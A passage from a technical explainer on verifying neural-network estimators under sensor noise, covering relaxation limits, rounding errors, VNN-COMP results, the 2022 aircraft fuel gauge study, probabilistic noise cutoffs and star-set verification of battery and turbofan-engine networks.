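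This looseness gets worse with depth because a loose bound in one layer can force an unnecessary relaxation in the next. Suppose the next layer contains ReLU(f(z) − 0.88). Since f(z) is never below 0.90, this neuron is always active and needs no relaxation. But CROWN's lower bound on f(z) is 0.85, so the neuron's input appears to range from −0.03 to 0.22. The verifier must therefore treat the neuron as undecided and use another triangle relaxation, with a gap of 0.026.

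Better lines cannot remove all of this looseness. When both readings are 0.9, t is 0 and the undecided neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.1. Even a program that uses all three sides of the triangle therefore cannot prove a bound better than 0.85. For *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues spent more than 22 years of processor time computing the best bounds that triangles allow for a range of image classifiers. These bounds did not significantly narrow the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could find. The gap came mainly from the relaxation itself rather than the shortcuts that fast verifiers take in computing it.

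This limit applies when a method treats each ReLU as a function of one number, its weighted sum t. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by treating the ReLU as a function of all the separate inputs that make up the sum. In the two-sensor network, z₂ is at least 0.9, so z₁ − z₂ is at most z₁ − 0.9. Zero is also at most z₁ − 0.9, and therefore

ReLU(z₁ − z₂) ≤ z₁ − 0.9.

Using this inequality in place of the triangle's upper line gives f(z) ≥ 0.5z₂ + 0.45 ≥ 0.90, the exact lower end, without splitting. A neuron with many inputs has very many such inequalities, so a program has to search for the useful ones.

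### A constant for every input, or a new calculation for each box

The two-sensor network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the 2-norm. This table compares the resulting output intervals with those from the methods above, for true values of 1 and −1 and the same noise bounds:

| Method | True value 1 | True value −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant, 2-norm | [0.859, 1.141] | [−0.141, 0.141] |
| Interval arithmetic | [0.80, 1.10] | [−0.10, 0] |
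| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [0.85, 1.10] | [−0.10, 0.10] |
| Linear bounds, best α | [0.85, 1.10] | [−0.10, 0] |
| Splitting | [0.90, 1.10] | [−0.10, 0] |

At −1, all the verification methods use the fact that the ReLU of z₁ + z₂ stays at zero, but the Lipschitz constant must also cover inputs where the network is steeper. At 1, interval arithmetic gives a wider interval than the Lipschitz constant. A poorly chosen α can also make linear bounds looser than those from interval arithmetic, as it does at −1. As with different bounds on K, an engineer can compute several of these intervals and combine them. At 1, the intersection of the Lipschitz interval with either linear interval is [0.859, 1.10].

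Engineers need to calculate a Lipschitz constant K only once, because the same K applies to every reading. If a better sensor halves the noise, the margin halves. A verifier's interval, by contrast, applies to only one input box. To attach a guaranteed margin to each displayed value, the device must run the verifier during operation, or engineers must verify enough boxes in advance to cover every possible reading.

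A verifier can also check all readings at once. Katz and colleagues describe a test that uses two copies of the network. The verifier must prove that their outputs differ by at most ε whenever their inputs are at most δ apart. This gives the same kind of guarantee as a Lipschitz constant, but for a single size of noise. The test doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small box, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues could complete the proof only for small networks. VNN-COMP's new file format supports properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. The 2026 competition included 100 ACAS Xu instances available only in this format, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

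### Rounding errors

The bounds so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million leaves 100 million, so then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Rounding can make the verifier's bounds slightly too narrow. The network in the device also rounds, so it doesn't compute exactly the same function as the network in the proof.

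In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For a typical ACAS Xu neuron, which has 50 inputs, that is three parts in a million. Later layers can amplify the error, but an engineer can bound it layer by layer and widen the output interval to include it. For a gauge that only needs to be right to within 1%, the widening will often be negligible. The error matters more when the verifier checks whether an output crosses a fixed threshold, because even a tiny error can reverse the answer.

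Reluplex used 64-bit floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 steps, it measured the accumulated rounding error and rebuilt its equations from the original ones if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. As of 2026, PyRAT's developers claim soundness under rounding only for calculations on CPUs, while the fastest verifiers rely on GPUs.

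In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the contest twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. On one set of 200 image-classification instances, the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 and α,β-CROWN reported violations in 29, so the two disagreed on at least 19. With no tolerance, the organizers counted no errors against NNV, and it came first on that set. With the tolerance, they counted 19 errors against it, and it came last.

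Allowing a tolerance changes the problem, because a property that holds under the exact limits may fail under the relaxed ones. In 2026, the organizers required every violating input to lie exactly within the input box, and they ran the network on each input with one fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier still received its points, but the result did not count as evidence against another verifier's proof.

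### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won both contests. It had already won the previous four, as Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. In the main part of the 2025 contest it settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%. About a third of the 2026 instances came from a single set of small text classifiers, all of which it settled, and without them its share was 91%.

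Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, settled 3,108 instances with no recorded errors. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT came third.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, as α,β-CROWN's results in 2026 show:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
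| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its instances let only one pixel vary. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, but they multiply intermediate results and use other operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. Their proposers had also removed the instances that a CROWN-like method could easily prove. On the CIFAR-100 networks, α,β-CROWN's share rose from 64.5% in 2025 to 80% in 2026. It settled only 38 of 60 instances in a new set that Kaulen had deliberately filled with difficult ones, many of which the same verifier had failed to settle in earlier 1,000-second runs.

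The scores also depend on how the organizers check the answers. They can test the input that comes with a claimed violation, but they accept a claimed proof unless someone finds a violation. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 instances, and no other verifier proved more than 123. The proposers had already removed the instances for which an attack found a violation, so the organizers could not tell from the contest whether ACT's proofs were sound. Another set contains violations that its designers hid from the usual attacks, and α,β-CROWN made its only recorded error of the 2026 contest on that set. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that a separate program can check as a long-term goal for verifiers.

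## The fuel gauge verified again in 2022, with its measurement model

In 2022 Sidrane and colleagues verified the aircraft fuel gauge again, with a deeper network and a newer method. Zakrzewski had used a grid procedure to compare a network with one hidden layer against lookup tables that represented the physics of the tank. Sidrane and colleagues kept most of the physics as formulas and combined them with the sensor noise and the network in a single optimization problem, whose solution is an upper limit on the gauge's error.

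Their network has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 ReLUs and about 3,300 adjustable numbers. It estimates the fuel mass from one set of readings in six millionths of a second. They also tried Bayesian inference by random sampling, which took an average of 26 seconds per estimate and sometimes did not settle near the true value. They avoided using earlier readings because an error in one estimate could carry over into the next.

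### From the tank to twelve readings

The state of the tank consists of the fuel mass m, the aircraft's roll and pitch, and the ambient air pressure P. The network receives nine pressure readings and three components of acceleration, each with its own noise. A pressure sensor gives

p = (ρA/c) · max(h − h_s, 0) + P + ζ,

where h is the height of the fuel surface at that point of the tank, h_s the height of the sensor, ρ the density of the fuel, A the magnitude of the acceleration and c a scaling constant. The maximum is there because a sensor above the surface registers only air pressure. Both heights change as the aircraft rolls and pitches, and the formula for h_s contains products of sines and cosines.

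If m̂ is the network's estimate, the verification problem is to

maximize |m − m̂|

over every allowed mass, roll, pitch and air pressure, and over every allowed value of the twelve noise terms. The maximum covers the whole estimation error, not only the effect of the noise.

This model holds the density ρ constant and the acceleration A at 10 m/s². In a level turn with 30 degrees of bank, the acceleration felt in the aircraft rises by about 15%, and so does the fuel pressure on every submerged sensor. The guarantee does not extend to such a turn unless the noise limits are wide enough to cover the added pressure. Sidrane and colleagues say that letting the constants vary would slow the calculation by adding multiplications.

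### Straight lines around the physics

A solver for linear problems cannot handle a sine or a product of two unknowns. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, had developed a way round this for networks that control machines, and the fuel gauge study uses the same technique. OVERT first breaks a long formula into small steps and gives each intermediate result a name. Every nonlinear step then involves a function of one variable, such as sin(v) or v². Products become functions of one variable too, through the identity

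uv = exp(log u + log v),

after a change of variables that makes both factors positive.

OVERT then encloses each of these functions between two chains of straight segments. Where a function curves upward, a chord between two points of its graph lies above it and a tangent lies below it. Where it curves downward, the chord lies below and the tangent above. For example, the function v² rises from 1 to 225 between v = 1 and v = 15, and a single chord exceeds it by up to 49. Four chords of equal width exceed it by at most 3.5²/4 = 3.06, or 1.4% of the function's range, and eight would reduce the gap to a quarter of that. OVERT places the corners of each chain to minimize the area between the chain and the curve. It also moves both chains slightly outward to guard against rounding errors.

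The enclosed model allows every reading the formulas allow, and a few more. Its largest error is therefore at least as large as the largest error under the formulas, so the limit is sound. Adding segments tightens the limit but increases the solver's computation.

Multiplication takes the most computation, because each product needs several logarithms and an exponential. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, OvertPoly, which bounds functions of several variables directly. On a simulated car steered by a network, OvertPoly finished in 66 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the OVERT-based verifier, but the set of states it calculated was about 60% larger in volume. On an adaptive cruise control problem, it was nine times faster and about 2% looser. Nobody appears to have repeated the fuel gauge study with OvertPoly.

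### One binary variable for each ReLU

The network needs no such enclosure, because a ReLU already consists of two straight pieces. The remaining difficulty is to state which piece applies. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give the encoding that the fuel gauge study uses. Suppose a neuron's input t lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and call its output y. Then y = ReLU(t) holds exactly when some a satisfies

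y ≥ 0,
y ≥ t,
y ≤ ua,
y ≤ t − l(1 − a),
a = 0 or a = 1.

When a = 1, the fourth line becomes y ≤ t, and since y ≥ t, y must equal t. When a = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable. The maximum in the pressure formula is also a ReLU, and the absolute value in |m − m̂| has a similar encoding.

The complete problem is then a mixed-integer program. A solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the third and fourth lines gives y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle used in linear relaxations of an undecided ReLU. The solver then uses branch and bound to fix binary variables at 0 or 1 where necessary.

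How long this takes depends heavily on l and u. If a program uses −10 and 10 for a neuron whose input stays between −0.2 and 0.2, the triangle is 5 high at t = 0 instead of 0.1. The final answer is the same, but the solver has to fix many more variables to reach it. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they calculated l and u for all possible images instead of only those within the allowed noise, the average time for the final search rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

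This approach is no longer the fastest way to verify a network alone. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the best verifiers no longer rely only on compact programs of this kind. The fuel gauge study still has reason to use one, because the physics of the tank can go into the same program as the network.

### Why the readings stay correlated

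As Zakrzewski had pointed out, a fuel gauge's possible readings do not fill a box, because some combinations of individually possible readings cannot occur together. In the mixed-integer program, the air pressure P is a single unknown that appears in all nine pressure formulas, so one sensor's reading cannot reflect the highest air pressure while its neighbour's reflects the lowest. The constraints define the set of possible readings implicitly, so nobody has to describe its shape, which may be complicated.

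The two-sensor network from the first section shows how much this can matter. Suppose the true value x is between 1 and 2, and the readings are z₁ = x + ζ₁ and z₂ = x + ζ₂, with errors of at most 0.1 in magnitude. Each reading then lies between 0.9 and 2.1. Bounding the network over that box gives outputs up to 2.1, and comparing these with true values as low as 1 suggests that the error could be as large as 1.1.

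With x in the program, the sum z₁ + z₂ is always positive, so only the neuron with input z₁ − z₂ needs a binary variable. If y is that neuron's output, the estimation error is

0.5(z₁ + z₂) − 0.5y − x = 0.5(ζ₁ + ζ₂) − 0.5y.

The unknown x has cancelled out. The error is the average of ζ₁ and ζ₂ when a = 0, and ζ₂ when a = 1. Neither error can exceed 0.1 in size, so the program returns 0.1, the exact answer. The grid method could not get below 0.1414.

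The correlation also tightens l and u. The separate ranges of the two readings would allow z₁ − z₂ to lie between −1.2 and 1.2. Sidrane and colleagues instead find each neuron's limits by maximizing and minimizing its input subject to the relaxed constraints of the whole program, which here gives −0.2 and 0.2.

Their own small example is a robot that locates itself in a room from its distances to two beacons in the corners of the back wall. Each measured distance is the square root of a sum of two squares, plus Gaussian noise, so the measurement model needs only enclosures of v² and √v. With each noise term limited to three standard deviations, the worst errors in the robot's two coordinates were 3.95 and 3.96 feet. Computing each figure took one solver call that covered the entire room, without a grid.

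### 7,488 cells

The fuel gauge did need a grid, because of the tank's shape rather than the network. No formula gives the height of the fuel surface in an irregularly shaped wing tank, so Sidrane and colleagues took it from tables computed with a design model of the tank. The tables list the height for each combination of fuel volume, roll and pitch. They divide the problem into 7,488 cells, and Sidrane and colleagues treat the listed heights as correct.

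Zakrzewski had evaluated the network only at the corners of such cells. Here the solver maximizes the error over each whole cell and over all air pressures and noise values simultaneously. Each variable in the tables still multiplies the computation required.

Enclosing the physics and writing out the constraints takes several minutes, so doing it separately for each cell would have taken days. Sidrane and colleagues did it once for all the cells, then copied the program and narrowed the limits for each cell. They also sampled random points in each cell before solving it. The largest error among these points is a lower bound on the cell's maximum error, so the solver can ignore every case that cannot exceed it. Sampling saved up to 16% of the time.

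The calculation took 1.52 hours on five servers with 148 processor cores. Dividing that time by the number of cells gives 0.73 seconds per cell. Without noise, the calculation took 0.72 hours, so the twelve additional unknowns only about doubled the time.

### Sampled, replayed and verified errors

The worst verified error was about 15%, and in most cells the limit was between 5% and 10%. That held at all four noise levels, from no noise to three standard deviations. Most of the error in those cells must therefore come from the network itself, and better sensors would do little to reduce it. Sidrane and colleagues suggest retraining, and they recommend more training data for the one extreme combination of roll and pitch where the largest errors occurred.

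A verified limit of 15% could mean that the gauge can really be that far off, or that the enclosure of the physics is loose. To find out which, they compared three curves of error against fuel mass:

- the largest error among 63,000 random samples for each range of fuel mass;
- the error at the solver's worst points, replayed through the original formulas and the network;
- the verified limit.

The replayed errors are errors the simulated gauge really makes. The true maximum must lie between them and the verified limit, and these two curves nearly coincided. So the enclosure added little, and the gauge can be almost as wrong as the limit allows. (The comparison uses the same height tables throughout, so it cannot reveal mistakes in them.)

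The sampled errors were much lower. With twelve noise terms, random samples rarely come near the worst case. The robot had only two, and all three of its curves were close together. If the worst error requires each of the twelve terms to be in the quarter of its range nearest the harmful end, a uniform random sample has a probability of (1/4)¹², or about one in 17 million, of meeting that condition, so 63,000 samples would almost certainly miss it.

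### Cutting off Gaussian noise

The study assumes Gaussian noise, which has no limits. Any error is possible, although large ones are extremely rare, and a program that allowed all of them could return no useful maximum. Sidrane and colleagues therefore cut the distribution off. A Gaussian error stays within three standard deviations (3σ) with probability 0.9973. If the twelve errors are independent, all of them stay within 3σ with probability

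0.9973¹² = 0.968.

The choice of cutoff makes a large difference with this many sensors:

| Limit on each error | Probability that all 12 stay within it | Probability that at least one does not | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1.0% | 99% | 1.17 hours |
| 2σ | 57% | 43% | 1.34 hours |
| 3σ | 96.8% | 3.2% | 1.52 hours |
| 4σ | 99.92% | 0.08% | – |

The study stops at 3σ, and the 4σ row follows from the same formula. Reducing the last probability to one in a billion would require limits of about 6.5σ, and the verified error would grow with the limits.

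*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) proves a short lemma that turns such a cutoff into a probability guarantee. If a region contains the input with probability at least p, and the output is acceptable for every input in that region, then the output is acceptable with probability at least p. For the gauge, this means that in any state the model covers, the error stays below the verified limit with probability at least 96.8%. The true probability may be higher, because noise outside the cutoff can also produce an error below the limit.

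Unlike Zakrzewski's testing at random points, this guarantee needs no assumption about how often each state of the tank occurs, and a bad network cannot pass by luck. But it puts no limit on the error in the remaining 3.2% of cases. In a gauge that takes ten sets of readings per second, the noise in at least one sensor would exceed 3σ about once every three seconds. If the manufacturer can state hard limits for the sensor noise, those limits can replace 3σ in the same program, and the guarantee then covers every case.

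#### When the noise model is wrong

Multiplying the twelve probabilities is correct only if the sensor errors are independent. At 3σ, wrongly assuming independence makes little difference for a single set of readings. Each sensor's error exceeds its limit with probability 0.0027, so the probability that at least one does is at most 12 × 0.0027 = 3.24%, however the errors are correlated. The guaranteed probability that all twelve stay within their limits falls from 96.81% to 96.76%. At 2σ it falls from 57% to 45%, and at 1σ this method gives no guarantee.

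Correlation over time is more serious. If errors are independent, a sensor that strays beyond 3σ is usually back within its limits at the next reading, a tenth of a second later. If the cause is a slow drift in temperature, the sensor may stay outside its limits for the rest of the flight. The 3.2% is then an average over many flights.

The guarantee is much more sensitive to the distribution of each error. If the true standard deviation is 50% larger than the assumed σ, limits of 3σ equal only two true standard deviations, and the probability falls from 96.8% to 57%. If every sensor instead has a constant bias of 1σ, the probability falls to 76%. Nothing in the verification reveals either problem.

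Without the assumption that the errors are Gaussian, Chebyshev's inequality still limits the probability of an error beyond kσ to 1/k², using only the mean and standard deviation. Keeping all twelve errors within their limits with a probability of 96.8% then requires 12/k² = 0.032, which gives limits of about 19σ. Most of the precision of the 3σ guarantee therefore comes from assuming that large errors are as rare as the Gaussian curve implies, and calibration data provide the least evidence about errors of that size.

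Another option is to derive the limits from recorded errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for systems that estimate their state from camera images, on the grounds that a worst-case noise bound may require strong assumptions. Conformal prediction ranks past errors by size. If 999 recorded errors and the next one all come from the same source in no particular order, the probability that the next one exceeds the largest on record is at most 1 in 1,000. The errors don't have to follow a Gaussian curve, but the recording conditions must match those in use.

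### Carrying the whole distribution through the network

If the distribution of the noise is known, cutting it off discards information. An error of 2.9σ in all twelve sensors at once then counts as much as an ordinary combination of errors. Several recent methods instead calculate how the noise affects the distribution of the output.

*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of the output when the inputs are Gaussian and the network has one hidden layer of ReLUs. The two-sensor network meets these conditions. Suppose the true value is 1 and each sensor's σ is 0.033, so that 3σ equals the earlier limit of 0.1. The difference z₁ − z₂ then has mean zero and standard deviation 0.047. When a Gaussian variable has mean zero, the mean of its ReLU is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), which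 is 0.019 here. The network subtracts half of this, so its average output is 0.991, with a standard deviation of 0.027.

The output interval of [0.90, 1.10] does not show that this network reads slightly low on average. A mean and a variance, however, do not bound the output, and because the output is not Gaussian, the usual three-standard-deviation probabilities do not apply. Thompson and McCrory tested their formulas on a network that estimates the health of lithium-ion cells from two measured quantities, and random sampling converged to the same values. The formulas are only approximate for networks with more than one hidden layer, such as the fuel gauge, which has three, because the inputs to the second hidden layer are no longer Gaussian.

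*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) gives guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that the output falls below any given value. The method divides the inputs into regions where a ReLU network is linear and integrates the noise density over each. For other activations, it first encloses the network between two ReLU networks. It works only on a bounded region, so Gaussian noise must still be truncated, and the paper's tests had only one to three noisy inputs.

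Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, bound the probability that a network with Gaussian inputs meets a safety condition. Their program splits the inputs into boxes and uses CROWN to try to prove that the condition holds everywhere or fails everywhere in each box. The probability of each box is easy to calculate. Adding up the probabilities of the safe boxes gives a lower limit on the probability of safety, and subtracting those of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper limit. The gap between the limits is the total probability of the boxes that CROWN cannot settle, and the program keeps splitting the most probable of these.

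For one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has five inputs, the program took 47 seconds to bound the probability between 98.5% and 100%. For networks that land a simulated rocket, which have nine inputs, the gap between the lower and upper bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. The fuel gauge has twelve noisy readings. Their distribution depends on the state of the tank, so the calculation would apply to only one state at a time.

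## Battery charge and engine life: noise spread over a sequence of readings

The fuel gauges of 1999 and 2022 estimate the fuel from sensor readings taken at a single moment. A network that estimates battery charge or engine wear usually receives a sequence of recent readings instead, because a battery's voltage changes with current and temperature as well as charge, and an engine wears out over many flights. Each reading has its own error, so the output interval depends on how many readings can be wrong at once, and in which combinations.

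In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) calculated output intervals for two such networks. One estimates a lithium-ion battery's state of charge, its remaining charge as a percentage of capacity. The other estimates a turbofan engine's remaining useful life, the time until it needs repair or replacement. In the experiments, both networks received the last 30 values of each input quantity. To verify them, Pal and colleagues extended NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, to accept sequences of any length.

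### Four noise patterns

Noise can affect one input quantity or all of them, and one time step or all of them. This gives four patterns, which differ greatly in the number of uncertain entries:

| Noise affects | Uncertain entries, battery | Uncertain entries, engine |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity, latest step | 1 | 1 |
| One quantity, all 30 steps | 30 | 30 |
| All quantities, latest step | 5 | 17 |
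| All quantities, all 30 steps | 150 | 510 |

The effect of a noise pattern depends on what the network computes. If the network averages one sensor's last 30 readings, each with an error of at most b, an error in one reading moves the average by at most b/30, while errors in all of them can move it by up to b. If the network instead computes the difference between the latest reading and the earliest, an error in the latest reading can move the difference by up to b, and errors in all readings by up to 2b. A constant offset in the sensor adds the same error to every reading, so it leaves the difference unchanged.

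A bound based on a 2-norm Lipschitz constant captures little of this. Its margin when all 150 battery entries have errors is always √150, or about 12.2, times its margin when only one does.

### Star sets

Pal and colleagues describe the possible readings with a star set. It has a centre z₀, a list of basis vectors v₁, …, v_m and a list of linear constraints on the numbers α₁, …, α_m. The star contains every point

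z = z₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m

for which the α's satisfy the constraints. The centre is the recorded sequence, and each basis vector represents one way in which the sequence can be wrong. For example, take four quantities recorded at four time steps, and suppose only the first quantity's second reading is uncertain, by up to 2. The star needs one basis vector, with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else, and the constraint −2 ≤ α₁ ≤ 2.

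A star with one basis vector per uncertain entry and separate limits on each α is an input box. Stars can also describe sets that are not boxes. A single basis vector with a 1 at every time step represents a constant offset, and constraints such as −0.1 ≤ α₂ − α₁ ≤ 0.1 represent slow drift by limiting how much the error changes from one reading to the next. Pal and colleagues tested neither offset nor drift, although both are common faults in real sensors.

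A linear layer with weights W and bias c turns a star into another star:

Wz + c = (Wz₀ + c) + α₁(Wv₁) + … + α_m(Wv_m).

A linear layer changes a star's centre and basis vectors but not its constraints, and the result is exact. Both networks also contain convolutional layers, which slide one short list of weights along the sequence. These layers are linear, so a star passes through them exactly too.

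For each undecided ReLU with input t, the verifier adds one variable for the neuron's output and the three constraints of the triangle relaxation. It finds exact limits on a star by solving linear programs, which take longer to solve as variables are added. An exact version of the method instead splits the star in two at t = 0, which can double the number of stars at every undecided neuron. Pal and colleagues used the approximate version.

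Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, apply the same definition to video, three-dimensional scans and graphs. They also use it for errors in the network's weights, such as those from rounding the weights to fit a small device. In one test on a digit classifier, they let the weights of one layer vary by about as much as rounding to 8 bits would change them. They proved that 69 out of 100 images would still be classified correctly, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

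### A parallelogram instead of a box

A small example shows what a star retains. Suppose one sensor reads 5 and then 3, and each reading can err by at most 1. The star has centre (5, 3) and basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and α₁ and α₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The network first computes

p = z₁ and t = z₁ + z₂ − 8,

and then returns 2·ReLU(p) − ReLU(t).

After the linear step, the star has centre (5, 0) and basis vectors (1, 1) and (0, 1). The possible pairs (p, t) form a parallelogram with corners (4, −2), (4, 0), (6, 2) and (6, 0). Interval arithmetic keeps only the separate ranges, 4 to 6 for p and −2 to 2 for t, which form a box with twice the area. The box includes the pair (4, 2), which would require a second reading of 6, but that reading cannot exceed 4. Interval arithmetic on this box gives an output interval of [6, 12].

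In the star, p is always positive and t is undecided. If y is the output of the undecided neuron, the upper side of the triangle is y ≤ t/2 + 1, and t equals α₁ + α₂. The network's output is therefore

10 + 2α₁ − y ≥ 9 + 1.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ ≥ 7.

The highest value is again 12, so the star gives [7, 12]. Cutting the star at t = 0 gives [8, 12], which is exact.

Now suppose the sensor's error is a constant offset, so α₁ and α₂ are equal. A star with the single basis vector (1, 1) describes this case, and even the approximate method gives the exact output interval, [8, 10]. The interval is 2 wide instead of 5, although the error limit is still 1.

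### Scoring an output interval

Pal and colleagues compared the output interval with a permitted band around the true value at each of 100 consecutive moments. Their first score, percentage sample robustness, is the share of moments at which the whole interval lies inside the band. Their second, percentage overlap robustness, gives partial credit by averaging, over all moments, the fraction of the interval's length that lies inside the band.

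In their illustration with five moments, the overlaps are 100%, 75%, 60%, 67% and 100%, which average 80%. Only two of the five intervals lie wholly inside the band, so the stricter score is 40%. (The paper gives 60%, although it names only two such moments.)

Pal and colleagues recommend the overlap score for applications that allow some flexibility, and the stricter score for those that need more caution. The overlap score guarantees much less. Suppose the permitted band is 45% to 55% charge and the output interval is 43% to 53%. The overlap is 80%, but the estimate won't necessarily be acceptable 80% of the time, because a noise bound limits only the size of each error, not its probability. If the sensors' errors stay at their most harmful values, the estimate could remain at 43% indefinitely.

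A low score does not prove that the network fails, because the approximate star method can give intervals wider than the network's true output range. A strict score of 0% means that there was no moment at which the method proved that the output stays within the limit.

### The battery

The battery data come from laboratory tests of a 3 Ah cell. The network's five inputs are voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current. Pal and colleagues trained it on a driving cycle at 25 °C and tested it on data recorded at −10 °C, with a permitted band of ±5% around the true charge. They set the noise limits as percentages of the mean:

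| Noise affects | Noise limit | Wholly inside band | Average overlap | Time per interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity, latest step | 1% to 10% | 100% | 100% | 0.7 s |
| One quantity, all steps | 1% to 10% | 100% | 100% | 21 s |
| All quantities, latest step | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0.77 s |
| | 2.5% | 0% | 73.87% | 0.83 s |
| | 5% | 0% | 35.95% | 0.90 s |
| All quantities, all steps | 1% | 100% | 100% | 36 s |
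| | 2.5% | 0% | 73.87% | 59 s |
| | 5% | 0% | 35.95% | 92 s |

With noise in all quantities, the strict score falls from 100% to 0% as the noise limit rises from 1% to 2.5%, but the intervals widen steadily. If they were all centred on the true charge, the overlap scores would imply that they are about 1.35 times as wide as the band at 2.5% noise and 2.8 times as wide at 5%, so doubling the noise would roughly double the width. On the same assumption, an interval would just fill the band at a noise limit of about 1.8%. That figure would be more useful than either score to an engineer choosing sensors.

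Adding noise to the 29 earlier time steps leaves both scores unchanged to two decimals. Pal and colleagues suggest that the latest step has the most influence on the output, but such close agreement suggests that this network bases its estimate almost entirely on the latest readings. It can do so because two of its inputs are averages, which already summarize the past. Including the earlier steps multiplied the computing time by about 30 for one quantity (the paper's text gives "almost three times") and by 47 to 102 for all five.

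The perfect scores for noise in a single quantity apply only to the third input, which Pal and colleagues chose at random. Noise of 10% in that input is harmless, but noise of 2.5% in all five is not, so most of the widening must come from the other four. A manufacturer deciding which sensor to improve would need the same test for each of those four inputs.

Two features of the noise model also limit what the percentages mean for a real battery. First, the model sets the noise as a percentage of the mean reading, which differs from a sensor's accuracy. An ammeter that shows charging as positive and discharging as negative can have a mean near zero, so the model would allow it almost no error. Second, the model lets the average voltage err independently of the voltage readings, although both come from the same sensor. A star could link their errors through shared α's, which might narrow the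 intervals.

### The engine

The engine data are simulated. NASA's widely used turbofan data set has 26 columns, of which Pal and colleagues kept 17 as inputs. They tested the network on one engine, with a permitted band of ±10 around its true remaining life. Each cell below gives the share of intervals wholly inside the band, then the average overlap, then the time per interval:

| Noise level | One quantity, latest step | One quantity, all steps | All quantities, latest step |
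|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 13%, 13%, 1.1 s | 13%, 13.31%, 33 s | 13%, 13%, 9.7 s |
| Middle | 13%, 13%, 1.2 s | 12%, 13.13%, 62 s | 13%, 13%, 10.3 s |
| Highest | 13%, 13%, 1.3 s | 8%, 12.64%, 108 s | 13%, 13%, 11.2 s |

(The paper's text gives these noise levels as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the mean, but its results table gives them as 1%, 2.5% and 5%.)

The low scores come mainly from the network's own errors rather than from noise. When only the latest step is uncertain, both scores are 13%, so the interval lies entirely outside the band at the other 87 moments. Since the interval always contains the output for the recorded readings, the network is wrong by more than 10 at those moments even without added noise. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network follows the true remaining life poorly. Better sensors would therefore not raise the scores much, though better training might.

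The noise pattern has the opposite effect on the engine results from its effect on the battery results. Noise in all 17 quantities at the latest step changes neither score, while noise in a single sensor at all 30 steps reduces the strict score from 13% to 8%. The overlap score falls by less than one percentage point, although five of the 13 moments that had a guarantee lose it.

Pal and colleagues left out the pattern with noise in all 510 entries because the calculation took too long. They also argue that noise is unlikely to affect every sensor for an extended period in an industrial setting. But a single fault in a shared power supply could disturb all the sensors for hours, though independent faults in all of them may be unlikely. If engineers know how such a fault changes each reading, they can represent it with a star that has one basis vector, which is far easier to verify than 510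 separate errors.

An engine's estimated remaining life should also fall as the engine ages. To check this, Pal and colleagues fitted a straight line to successive limits of the output interval and regard its downward slope as a guarantee. The slope doesn't guarantee a continuous fall, because individual limits can still rise from one moment to the next.

### ForMuLA and the bearing-life estimator

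Aviation engineers use slightly different terms for these properties. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes stability as the response to small disturbances around training data points, and robustness as the response to inputs near the boundary of the intended operating conditions. Most of what Pal and colleagues call robustness is therefore closer to what Cofer calls stability.

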